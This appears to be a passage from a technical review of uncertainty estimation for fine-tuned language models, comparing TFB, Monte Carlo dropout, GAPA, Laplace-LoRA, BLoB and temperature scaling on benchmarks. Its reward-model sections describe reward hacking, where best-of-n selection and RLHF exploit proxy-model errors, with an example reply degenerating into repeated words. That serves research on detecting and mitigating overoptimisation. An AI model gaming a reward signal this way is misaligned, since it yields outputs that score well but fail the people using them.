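The theorem also gives no reason to prefer a tolerance of 0.3% to one of 0.1% or 1%. Ordinary variational inference sets λ to 1/n for n training examples. If the loss rises with the square of σ and the prior is wide, it chooses the σ at which the NLL has risen by M/(2n), where M is the number of noisy weights. For a million noisy weights and 640 examples, that would be a rise of 781 nats per question. The quadratic approximation would break down long before then, but a limit of 0.0012 is still far stricter. It corresponds to a tiny λ and a much narrower distribution than ordinary variational inference would choose. A strict limit is sensible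 in practice, because very large noise would ruin the model.

### The tolerance decides the amount of uncertainty

Unlike a fitted calibration temperature, TFB's search does not adjust for how overconfident the model is. It would add noise to even a perfectly calibrated adapter until it reached the tolerance, which would probably make the model underconfident.

Changing the criterion can change the result considerably. On Winogrande-medium, an ordinary adapter with TFB had an ECE of 10.0 points when Shi and colleagues limited the NLL, and 6.1 when they instead allowed 1% of the anchor answers to change. For the older Llama-2-7B, they set the tolerance to 1% or 0.5% depending on how badly the adapter had overfitted. That is hard to judge without labelled questions, and anyone who has them could fit a temperature instead. The number of anchors mattered much less, with no clear trend between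 100 and 2,000.

### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

Shi and colleagues tested TFB on ordinary adapters and on adapters trained with BLoB (Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation by Backpropagation), which learns a mean and a standard deviation for every entry of A during fine-tuning. For the BLoB adapters, they kept the learned means, discarded the standard deviations and used TFB to set the noise. The table gives ECE in percentage points, with NLL in brackets.

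| Task | Ordinary adapter | Ordinary + TFB | BLoB means | BLoB means + TFB | Monte Carlo dropout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winogrande-small | 17.0 (0.88) | 13.0 (0.68) | 15.4 (0.74) | 8.2 (0.55) | 16.1 (0.83) |
| Winogrande-medium | 13.8 (0.68) | 10.0 (0.53) | 9.4 (0.47) | 3.8 (0.40) | 13.1 (0.64) |
| ARC-Challenge | 16.4 (1.20) | 11.6 (0.85) | 12.4 (0.73) | 6.5 (0.53) | 13.7 (0.99) |
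| ARC-Easy | 7.0 (0.46) | 5.1 (0.33) | 4.9 (0.29) | 2.4 (0.23) | 6.7 (0.45) |
| OpenBookQA | 9.8 (0.61) | 7.2 (0.46) | 6.4 (0.37) | 2.7 (0.33) | 9.8 (0.62) |
| BoolQ | 8.7 (0.52) | 7.4 (0.42) | 6.3 (0.32) | 3.1 (0.27) | 8.0 (0.49) |

On ARC-Challenge, TFB lowered the ordinary adapter's ECE from 16.35 to 11.63 and its NLL from 1.20 to 0.85. It improved both measures on all six tasks and changed accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. But it cut ECE by less than 30% on every task, so the adapters remained clearly overconfident. Laplace-LoRA's NLL figures in this paper are doubtful, but it had a lower ECE than TFB on all six tasks when both started from adapters trained with a weight penalty.

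TFB worked much better on BLoB's means, where it cut ECE by about half or more on most tasks. BLoB adds noise to the weights throughout training, so it probably settles on weights that tolerate noise. Consistent with this, the average σ found by the searches was higher for BLoB's means (0.0052 to 0.0063) than for ordinary adapters (0.0038 to 0.0045).

Part of the advantage comes from BLoB's means, which even without noise had a lower NLL than the ordinary adapter with TFB on five of the six tasks. BLoB's learned standard deviations added little beyond TFB's single σ, which gave a lower ECE than the full BLoB method on four tasks. How the adapter was trained therefore matters at least as much as how the noise is distributed.

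Training on more data left less overconfidence to correct. On the six datasets combined, with two passes over about 20,000 examples, TFB lowered the ECE from 4.7 to 1.1 but the NLL only from 0.35 to 0.34. Stopping after one pass, without adding noise, gave an ECE of 1.5 but lower accuracy (85.0%, compared with 86.5% for TFB). Shi and colleagues did not compare TFB with temperature scaling, which Samplawski and colleagues later found competitive with TFB.

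The noise in these experiments seems larger than a 0.3% tolerance would allow. In one test, the anchors came from the Winogrande-small test set, again without labels. The adapter answered about 78% of the questions correctly. If it was overconfident throughout, its ECE of 17.0 implies an average confidence of about 95%, and its ECE of 11.2 with TFB implies about 89%. With two options per question, the NLL of the model's own answers would be at most 0.07 at 95% average confidence and at least 0.11 at 89%, an increase of more than half. The search must have used a looser limit or a different measure, so someone who follows the published settings may get much less noise.

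### Questions unlike the training data

Shi and colleagues also trained adapters on OpenBookQA and tested them on the similar ARC questions and on university chemistry and physics. They ran TFB once with anchors from the training data and once with anchors from test data. The table gives the ECE.

| Test questions | Ordinary adapter | + TFB, training anchors | + TFB, test anchors | BLoB means | + TFB, training anchors |
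| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 14.5 | 6.5 | 13.4 | 11.2 | 6.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 10.8 | 5.7 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| Chemistry | 32.5 | 14.6 | 29.7 | 26.7 | 18.5 |
| Physics | 38.4 | 19.7 | 36.2 | 25.4 | 20.5 |

TFB roughly halved the ordinary adapter's ECE on all four sets when it used training anchors, but it hardly helped on chemistry or physics when it used test anchors. Shi and colleagues describe the effect of the anchor source as minimal, which is true of most of their other results but not of these.

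The training-anchor figures are probably less reliable. Adapters trained with a very small weight penalty had almost the same starting ECE and nearly the same σ, but TFB lowered their ECE only from 34.8 to 27.2 on chemistry and from 38.5 to 35.9 on physics. The results for BLoB's means are more consistent, since test anchors gave an ECE of 17.2 on chemistry and 16.8 on physics. With TFB, BLoB's means had an NLL of 1.36 on chemistry and 1.46 on physics. Noise made the models less overconfident on these subjects, but their probabilities were still about as poor as uniform ones, which have an NLL of 1.39.

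### Search time and memory

TFB's search always uses 500 examples and at most five rounds, so its running time depends little on the size of the training set. The table compares the search with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning for five passes over the data, at batch size 4 on one A100 GPU.

| Dataset | Training examples | Fine-tuning | TFB search | Relative time | Relative memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
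| Winogrande-small | 640 | 338 s | 1,203 s | 3.56 | 0.80 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,251 | 1,238 s | 1,246 s | 1.01 | 0.60 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | 6,489 s | 1,452 s | 0.22 | 0.55 |

The search stores no gradients, so it needs less memory and can use larger batches. With a batch size of 12, it took 446 seconds on Winogrande-small.

These times do not include training the adapter. On BoolQ, fine-tuning and the search at batch size 4 would together take 7,941 seconds, compared with 7,251 for BLoB. BLoB's total was lower on all six datasets, although Shi and colleagues point out that it excludes the time spent tuning BLoB's settings. TFB therefore mainly saves time for people who already have an adapter.

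Averaging ten noisy passes also raised the running time on the combined test set from 118 to 1,114 seconds. Adding noise only to the last layer cut this to 182 seconds, because the passes could share the computation in the earlier layers. ECE rose only slightly, from 1.05 to 1.14.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout is an older way to estimate uncertainty from randomness inside a network. Dropout sets a random share of the neurons' outputs to zero at each training step, so that the network doesn't rely too much on any one neuron. Developers normally switch it off after training. As *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains, Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on and runs the same input several times, with a new random set of outputs zeroed each time. The average of the results is the prediction, and their spread is a sign of uncertainty.

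Gal and Ghahramani gave dropout a Bayesian interpretation in 2016. Each mask selects a different set of weights, and under certain assumptions, training with dropout fits the resulting distribution over weights to the posterior. *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024) uses this interpretation to draw weights for a language model that chooses between actions.

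The justification for estimating uncertainty with random dropout masks depends on how the model was trained. If it was trained without dropout, training never fitted the distribution of masked networks to the data. The spread of their predictions would then show how sensitive the model is to losing neurons, which need not match what the training data leave uncertain.

The user also chooses the dropout rate, and a higher rate produces more variance. Suppose a neuron adds 2 to a logit. At a rate of 0.1, the network drops the neuron in 10% of passes and scales its contribution up to 2.22 in the others, which keeps the mean at 2 and gives a variance of 0.44. At a rate of 0.5, the variance is 4. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) used 100 masks per token in a language model and also found that measured epistemic uncertainty rose with the dropout rate.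 *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) attributes the method's poorer calibration relative to ensembles largely to its dependence on this rate.

Monte Carlo dropout may also fail to show higher uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. On small artificial problems, *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) found that Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks became less certain away from the training data, while Monte Carlo dropout tended to give similar uncertainty everywhere.

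The Llama-3.1-8B results are no more encouraging. Shi and colleagues trained adapters with a dropout rate of 0.1, and the ECE was within one percentage point of the ordinary adapter's on every task except ARC-Challenge. The dropout was probably too weak to have much effect because it applied only to the adapter and left the frozen weights the same in every pass.

### Gaussian Process Activations

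TFB and Monte Carlo dropout both need several passes, and averaging over them can change the model's answers. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) introduces Gaussian Process Activations (GAPA), which avoids both problems by keeping the weights fixed and treating the outputs of the activation functions as uncertain. An activation function is the simple nonlinear step that follows a layer's matrix multiplication. GAPA replaces it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Given a function's values at some points, a Gaussian process supplies a mean and a variance at every other point.

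Before deployment, GAPA runs the network once over a set of reference inputs, normally the training data, and stores the inputs z_1, …, z_m to the chosen activation function. It gives the Gaussian process φ as its prior mean and the exact values φ(z_i) as its observations. The mean at a new input z is then

μ(z) = φ(z) + Σ_i a_i(z) · [φ(z_i) − φ(z_i)] = φ(z),

where a_i(z) is the weight of observation i. Every bracket is zero because the observations agree with the prior mean, so the mean output never changes.

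The variance does change with z. It is

v(z) = k(z, z) − kᵀ · (K + σ_n²·I)⁻¹ · k,

where the kernel k(z, z′) measures how similar two inputs are, the vector k compares z with the stored inputs, K compares the stored inputs with one another, and σ_n² is a tiny constant for numerical stability. With one stored input and a kernel of exp(−distance²/2), the variance is about 0 at the stored input, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and almost 1 at a distance of 3. GAPA sets the scale of the kernel from simple statistics of the stored values, without using labels.

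GAPA then carries the variance forward together with the ordinary activations. If a neuron computes 2·h_1 − h_2, and its inputs have variances of 0.1 and 0.2, its output has a variance of 4 · 0.1 + 1 · 0.2 = 0.6. This calculation assumes the inputs are independent. In a transformer's attention layers, GAPA also treats the attention weights as certain, because the variance would otherwise grow quickly from layer to layer. After a single pass, each logit has a mean and a variance. For language models, GAPA draws 512 sets of logits from these values without running the network again.

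The claim that predictions are preserved applies only to the mean logits. As with the Laplace approximation, averaging over the logits' uncertainty can change the top option. For example, the probit-based formula that GAPA uses for classifiers shrinks a logit of 2 with a variance of 9 to 0.94, which is below a logit of 1.5 with zero variance. A user who wants the original answers needs to take them from the mean logits and use the variances only for confidence.

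Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues tested an earlier version, which was slow to use, on three regression tasks in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Pre-Trained Neural Networks via Activation-Level Gaussian Processes* (2025). The 2026 version groups the stored inputs into clusters and uses only the 50 cluster centres nearest to each new input.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this version detected unfamiliar images better than Monte Carlo dropout but was less well calibrated than the original network. Disagreement between draws separated digits from pictures of clothing with an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.944 for dropout. The ECE was 0.005 for the original network and 0.016 for this version, though an appendix table lists the latter as 0.049.

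Bergna and colleagues also applied GAPA to Llama-3.2-3B. They stored about 12 million activation inputs from Wikipedia articles and tested whether average epistemic uncertainty could distinguish other Wikipedia passages from general web text. With about 1,000 or more cluster centres, GAPA did better than the entropy of the model's rescaled probabilities, even though they had chosen the temperature that gave the entropy its best AUROC on the test passages. Last-layer Laplace did no better than chance because its estimated curvature was close to zero.

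As Bergna and colleagues acknowledge, Llama had most likely been trained on similar web text, so the passages were unfamiliar only compared with the stored Wikipedia data. Most people who download a language model don't have its training data and would have to choose the reference text themselves. GAPA's epistemic uncertainty would then measure how far a question is from that text, which may not reflect what the model learned in training. Storing 100,000 cluster centres as reference points, at 3,072 numbers each, also takes about 0.6 gigabytes of memory per layer in 16-bit precision. The language-model experiment did not test whether GAPA's uncertainty predicts wrong answers.

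## A reward model that discounts uncertain scores

On multiple-choice questions, one fitted temperature gave most of the improvement that the Laplace approximation gave. But a temperature doesn't help when a system only uses which answer scores highest, such as when it chooses answers with a reward model.

A reward model is a language model whose output layer gives a single number, the score r, for a prompt and an answer. People compare pairs of answers, and training adjusts the scores to predict which answer they prefer. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

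P(answer 1 preferred) = sigmoid(r_1 − r_2).

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons between them. Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), further training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

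### Overoptimisation

Suppose one answer in 100 is bad but has a feature that makes the reward model wrongly give it the highest score. Best-of-4 selection returns such an answer 4% of the time, best-of-64 47% of the time, and best-of-500 99% of the time. Selection mostly helps when n is small, because the reward model is right about the other answers, but it mostly returns the bad answers when n is large. As n grows, the true quality of the selected answer rises and then falls, while its score keeps rising. This is called overoptimisation or reward hacking.

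Having people judge enough answers to measure this would be very expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced a cheaper set-up that replaces human judges with a "gold" reward model. The gold model labels the pairs used to train a proxy reward model, then scores the answers that the proxy selects. The relationship between proxy and gold scores was similar for best-of-n and reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning had to move further from the original model for the same effect.

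A developer could stop at the best n, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the hacking threshold, but finding it requires some measure of true quality. More preference data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) models the best achievable gain in gold score as a linear function of √log M, where M is the number of training comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6.

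### A separate penalty for each answer

Unlike a temperature, a penalty based on each answer's own variance can change which answer comes first:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 5.0 | 4.6 | A |
| Score divided by 2 | 2.5 | 2.3 | A |
| Variance of the score | 1.0 | 0.1 | |
| Score minus variance | 4.0 | 4.5 | B |

Multiplying the variance by any number above 0.44 before subtracting it would also select B. If both answers had the same variance, no multiplier would change the choice. The penalty therefore helps only if overrated answers tend to have larger variances than the others.

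### The Laplace approximation on a reward model

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applied Laplace-LoRA to a reward model, which gave each score r a variance Λ. The paper tried two penalised scores, r − k·√Λ and r − k·Λ.

The models were small even for their time. The proxy had 70 million parameters and the language model that wrote the answers had 1.4 billion, both from the Pythia family. The gold scorer was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on human preferences.

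Yang and colleagues sampled 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts. They then estimated the result for each n by averaging over all possible sets of n sampled answers. With three answers and n = 2, for example, there are three pairs. The answer with the highest proxy score is selected in two pairs and the answer with the second-highest in one, so the estimate is two thirds of the first answer's gold score plus one third of the second's.

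The results appear only as plots. Without a penalty, the gold score eventually fell as n grew. Both penalties improved the score considerably, and the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better. Values of k up to 30 hurt the score more with the standard-deviation penalty, probably in part because a standard deviation of 0.3 corresponds to a variance of only 0.09, so the same k gives a weaker variance penalty when uncertainty is small.

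Averaging the scores of several reward models also did much better than using one. Adding Laplace penalties to this ensemble improved it further.

This evidence is promising but limited. Yang and colleagues compared several values of k using gold scores, which a developer would not normally have. They also state in their conclusion that the method achieved the highest gold reward in RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the original model, but they report no results for this. They do include an example reply from unpenalised RLHF, which degenerates into repeating "quality" and "integrity" and has a proxy score of 7.1 but a gold score of −0.9.

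### How large the penalty should be

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a value for k instead of tuning it. In RLHF, a coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for leaving the original model. They imagine an adversary who can shift the distribution of an answer's reward towards lower values, but pays β times the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old one. The adversary's best choice gives the answer an effective score of

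−β · log E[exp(−r/β)],

which equals μ − σ²/(2β) for a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². With β = 0.5, this is the "score minus variance" rule from the example.

Hahami and colleagues use the same β for both penalties only for simplicity. A Bayesian derivation without an adversary gives μ + σ²/(2β), which rewards uncertainty. The case for penalizing uncertainty therefore depends on expecting the search for high scores to exploit the reward model's errors.

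The formula also connects three ways in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) of combining an ensemble's scores. A very large β gives the mean, a β close to zero gives the lowest score, and the Gaussian version gives the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

The Gaussian version can lower a score too much. If five reward models score an answer 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1, the mean is 4.2 and the variance is 3.2. At β = 0.25, the Gaussian formula gives −2.2, below every individual score, while the exact formula gives 1.4. A variance estimated from five models also has a typical error of about 71%. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian version for small ensembles, because these estimate the finer details of the distribution even less reliably than the variance. They did not test the formula experimentally.

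### Learning the variance from preferences

A reward model can also learn to output a variance. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to give a mean and a standard deviation for each answer's score. The training loss averages the preference probability over both answers' score distributions. Suppose the model scores the preferred answer 2 points below the other. Without variance, the correct preference gets a probability of 12% and the loss is 2.13. If the difference in scores has a variance of 9, the probability rises to about 28% and the loss falls to 1.27. Training therefore raises the variance where the model tends to be wrong.

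Sun and colleagues use the average overlap between an answer's reward distribution and those of other recent answers as the penalty. They argue that variance matters only relative to the differences between means. In RLHF with an ordinary reward model, the win rate peaked at around step 600 and then declined, while with the new model it improved for longer and reached a higher peak. The new model's uncertainty estimates were higher for maths, law and foreign-language text than for familiar chat, whereas an ensemble of five reward models gave nearly the same estimates for all of them.

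However, the overlap measure can penalise an answer with an exceptionally high or very uncertain score less than an ordinary answer, which is the opposite of what is needed to prevent overoptimisation. A lower overlap gives a smaller penalty. Two identical Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1 have an overlap of 1. Raising one standard deviation to 10 lowers the overlap to 0.44, and moving one mean by 3 points instead lowers it to 0.32.

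### Errors that all the reward models share

The main objection to ensembles is that reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model may share its errors, and so agree on a wrong score. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, suspected this after finding that disagreement was only weakly related to error, with a rank correlation of at most 0.36.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested the idea by pretraining five versions of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed within each size. They fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. In one test, a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries. Its picks averaged 2.88 when it scored them itself, 2.63 when models with the same pretraining scored them, and 2.35 when models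 with different pretraining did. The overrating measured with same-pretraining models was therefore only about half of that measured with different-pretraining models.

Different pretraining also made ensembles more useful. A larger reward model compared the selected summaries with ordinary ones from the original language model:

| Reward model | Win rate using the mean | Win rate using the mean minus the standard deviation |
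| --- | --- | --- |
| Single model | 85.3% | – |
| Five models, same pretraining | 87.3% | 87.2% |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90.0% | 89.5% |

Averaging helped, but penalising disagreement added nothing here.

Even in the ensembles with different pretraining, the members shared some errors. After RLHF with one of these ensembles, about half of an assistant's answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries became about twice as long. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles show uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that all members can extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the training data.

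Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone can't reveal an error shared by all the reward models. If every model scores an answer 5, the answer may deserve a 5, or it may deserve a 2 and every model overrates it by 3.

An ensemble's average can even be more reliable when its members disagree more. The table compares two ensembles of five reward models, in which every model has a total error variance of 1.

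| Variance of shared error | Variance of each model's own error | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

Yang and colleagues assumed independent errors, as in the first row, when they combined Laplace variances across an ensemble. Their reward models all started from the same pretrained model, so the true variance of the average was probably larger than they calculated. Applying the Laplace approximation to a single reward model doesn't avoid this problem, because it leaves out errors in the frozen weights.

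Afrin and Shihab also compared ways of combining five reward models on GSM8K, with 32 answers per question. The plain mean selected a correct answer on 12 of 120 test questions, and the uncertainty penalty did so on 13. Most questions had no correct answer to select because the language model was so weak, so these results provide little evidence about which rule is better.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

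One reply to the objection is to penalise answers that look unfamiliar, even when several reward models agree about them. A Laplace approximation on the last layer can do this. It gives the score a variance of zᵀ·H⁻¹·z, where z is the list of activations entering the layer. In the simplified version that *RewardUQ* (2026) tests, H depends only on the differences between the activations of paired training answers, not on which answer people preferred. The variance is large when z points in a direction along which the answers in each training pair differed little. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a similar formula to penalise distance from the original model's typical answers.

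*RewardUQ* compares this method with dropout and two kinds of ensemble, and none of them is best in every case. Starting from a model already tuned as a reward model made a larger difference for the methods that keep the language model frozen. The comparison does not cover overoptimisation.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested an unfamiliarity penalty in best-of-n selection. They trained a small network to predict a reward model's activations on ordinary answers to GSM8K training questions. The network's prediction error tends to be larger on unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of it from the reward model's score. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated up to 512 answers per question. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

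| Dataset | Score only | Score minus penalty | Penalty only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalised score at n = 512 beat the unpenalised score at its best n, so the penalty helped more than stopping at that n would have. But choosing the most familiar answer regardless of score worked almost as well on GSM8K and better on the other two datasets. Much of the benefit may therefore come from favouring typical answers, which tend to follow the requested format. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was a long, wrong answer that ignored the format, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

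This approach can miss errors in answers that look ordinary. Lists already made up about 8% of the preference data in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, so a single answer with a list might not look unusual enough to get a large penalty. The system could also reject an answer that is unusual because it is exceptionally good. To find such mistakes, a developer needs outside evidence, such as new human judgements of the answers the system selects.

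## Rescaling and posterior methods tested side by side

Most comparisons so far come from papers that introduced one of the methods, and several of those papers copied their baselines from earlier work. Samplawski and colleagues built the Bayesian Adaptation Gym to run nine methods with the same code, data and adapters. Several of them also developed ScalaBL, one of the nine, so they aren't entirely neutral.

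The researchers tested Qwen3 text models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and Qwen3-VL models, which also accept images, with 2, 4 and 8 billion. Every model had rank-8 LoRA adapters on its output layer and on two matrices in each attention layer. Methods that sample weights used ten draws, and each result is an average over four random seeds. They took each method's settings from its original code and did not tune them for Qwen3.

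Six of the methods in the benchmark were discussed earlier: ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning with a weight penalty, temperature scaling, the Laplace approximation, TFB and Monte Carlo dropout. The other three are deep ensembles, BLoB and ScalaBL. The benchmark does not include SWAG.

A deep ensemble here consists of ten adapters trained separately with different random seeds. Averaging their probabilities requires no assumption about the shape of the posterior, but training takes ten times as long as for a single adapter.

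BLoB learns a posterior during fine-tuning. At each training step, it runs the model with

W = W0 + B · (A_μ + A_σ ∘ ε),

where A_μ and A_σ hold the learned means and standard deviations for the adapter matrix A, ε is fresh Gaussian noise and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. Training maximizes

log P(D | W) − β · KL(q(A) ‖ P(A)).

The KL penalty keeps the standard deviations from shrinking to zero.

ScalaBL works in the same way but puts the noise on a short list of numbers s between the two matrices:

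W = W0 + B · diag(s_μ + s_σ ∘ ε) · A.

At rank 8, a layer with 4,096 inputs needs 32,768 standard deviations in BLoB and only 8 in ScalaBL.

### Tasks with little left to learn

Samplawski and colleagues argue that earlier tests mostly used tasks with too little "headroom", or room for fine-tuning to improve the model. Qwen3-8B answered 91.2% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly before fine-tuning and 91.8% after. The adapter learned almost nothing, so a test on this dataset mainly measures how well each method corrects the model's confidence. The table shows the accuracy and NLL of 8-billion-parameter models on ARC-Challenge and three image tasks.

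| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | NLL before | NLL after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 91.2% | 91.8% | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| SLAKE (yes-or-no questions about medical scans) | 78.9% | 89.2% | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| SRQA (which of four formulas produced a curve) | 67.3% | 96.6% | 1.92 | 0.09 |
| MathVerse (maths problems with diagrams) | 50.2% | 51.3% | 1.75 | 4.76 |

OpenBookQA also has little headroom. The next table gives the NLL there for each size of text model.

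| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Temperature scaling | Deep ensemble | Laplace | BLoB | ScalaBL | TFB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 1.213 | 0.782 | 1.063 | 0.925 | 0.741 | 0.785 | 0.909 |
| 1.7B | 0.637 | 0.506 | 0.616 | 0.516 | 0.506 | 0.541 | 0.535 |
| 4B | 0.613 | 0.292 | 0.463 | 0.312 | 0.294 | 0.285 | 0.429 |
| 8B | 0.350 | 0.221 | 0.285 | 0.245 | 0.217 | 0.210 | 0.268 |
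| 14B | 0.281 | 0.158 | 0.131 | 0.276 | 0.159 | 0.134 | 0.188 |

Temperature scaling matched BLoB on every model except the smallest and had a lower NLL than TFB on all five. Samplawski and colleagues still list TFB among the most promising methods, which is hard to reconcile with these results. However, they applied TFB only to ordinary adapters, and Shi and colleagues had found that it works much better on BLoB's means.

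BLoB did better on the two ARC datasets. On ARC-Challenge, its NLL with the 0.6B model was 0.90, compared with 1.06 for temperature scaling. Part of that gap comes from BLoB's higher accuracy, which was 63.3%, compared with 60.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. With the 14B model, temperature scaling did better, with an NLL of 0.22 compared with 0.26 for BLoB.

The Laplace approximation did badly on ARC with the larger models. On ARC-Challenge, it lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 91.2% to 87.9% and raised its ECE from 7.9 to 42.9 percentage points. The corrected model must have been extremely underconfident, with an average confidence of perhaps 45%, because overconfidence can't produce an ECE that high when only 12% of the answers are wrong. The likely cause is the prior precision, which sets most of the variance when a model is almost certain of its training answers. A procedure that worked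 for LLaMA-2-7B may leave far too much variance in Qwen3.

A second group, Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026), has since rerun part of the benchmark on Qwen3-4B in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning*. They used the same code for all nine methods and got nearly the same NLL on OpenBookQA: 0.293 for temperature scaling, 0.299 for BLoB and 0.285 for ScalaBL.

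Sahin and colleagues also added a new posterior method, RA-LMC, based on Langevin sampling, which adds Gaussian noise to every training step so that the weights keep moving and spend more time where the posterior is high. Weights saved during training serve as draws from the posterior. The gradient from a small batch of examples is occasionally far off, and one such gradient can move the weights far in the wrong direction. RA-LMC therefore computes three gradients, takes their geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all three) and limits how far a fourth can pull the step away from it. They prove that the method converges with a particular rule for the step size. For language models, they replaced that rule with the standard optimiser AdamW, which the proof doesn't cover.

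| Method | OpenBookQA: NLL | OpenBookQA: ECE | SLAKE: NLL | SLAKE: ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature scaling | 0.293 | 3.1 | 0.278 | 3.6 |
| BLoB | 0.299 | 2.8 | 0.242 | 2.1 |
| ScalaBL | 0.285 | 3.5 | 0.254 | 3.5 |
| RA-LMC | 0.264 | 3.0 | 0.254 | 5.1 |

RA-LMC had a lower NLL than temperature scaling, by about 0.03 on OpenBookQA and 0.02 on SLAKE. Its ECE was about the same on OpenBookQA and worse on SLAKE. It also had slightly higher accuracy than every other method on both datasets, which explains part of the improvement in NLL.

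### More headroom, same result

If low headroom hid the advantage of posterior methods, that advantage should appear on the tasks Samplawski and colleagues added. The table gives the NLL of Qwen3-VL-8B on four image tasks. MMStar consists of questions that a model can't answer without the picture.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Temperature scaling | Deep ensemble | Laplace | BLoB | ScalaBL | TFB |
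| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SLAKE | 0.980 | 0.270 | 0.716 | 0.320 | 0.276 | 0.265 | 0.582 |
| MMStar | 4.291 | 0.962 | 1.707 | 1.027 | 1.246 | 0.964 | 3.146 |
| MathVerse | 4.757 | 1.136 | 1.849 | 1.107 | 1.218 | 1.072 | 3.180 |
| SRQA | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.132 | 0.093 | 0.102 | 0.141 | 0.091 |

SRQA had the most room for improvement of the four tasks, yet no posterior method was noticeably better than ordinary fine-tuning. With 10,000 training examples, the model learned the task without becoming overconfident, so the posterior methods had no overconfidence to correct. ScalaBL and the ensemble worsened the NLL.

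The largest corrections were on MMStar and MathVerse, where the model had about 1,500 training examples and learned little from them. Temperature scaling again provided most of the improvement. ScalaBL's lower NLL on MathVerse came with higher accuracy (58.4%, compared with 51.3% for ordinary fine-tuning), so it may have produced a better adapter rather than better uncertainty estimates. The headroom criticism fairly describes the older datasets, but training set size seems to matter more.

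### How the amount of training data changes the ranking

Winogrande allows a direct test because it has nested training sets of different sizes and a single test set. The table gives the NLL of Qwen3-8B.

| Method | 160 examples | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.03 | 2.61 | 1.42 | 0.36 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Deep ensemble | 2.54 | 1.80 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
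| Laplace | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| BLoB | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| ScalaBL | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| TFB | 2.06 | 1.87 | 0.99 | 0.36 |

Samplawski and colleagues found that temperature scaling had the lowest NLL of nine methods on the two smallest training sets. BLoB, ScalaBL and the Laplace approximation beat it only with 2,558 examples, and with 10,234 the differences had mostly disappeared. They conclude that Bayesian methods are most useful when training data is scarce, which is true in comparison with uncorrected fine-tuning but not with temperature scaling.

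With 160 or 640 examples, the corrections removed most of the overconfidence, but every method would still have had a lower NLL if it had given all its answers the same confidence, equal to its accuracy. For temperature scaling with 640 examples, a constant confidence of 76% gives an NLL of 0.55.

Temperature scaling's results are harder to interpret because Samplawski and colleagues set aside 30,164 labelled validation questions to fit the temperature. Someone with only 160 training examples would not have that many, although a few hundred would probably have been enough to fit it.

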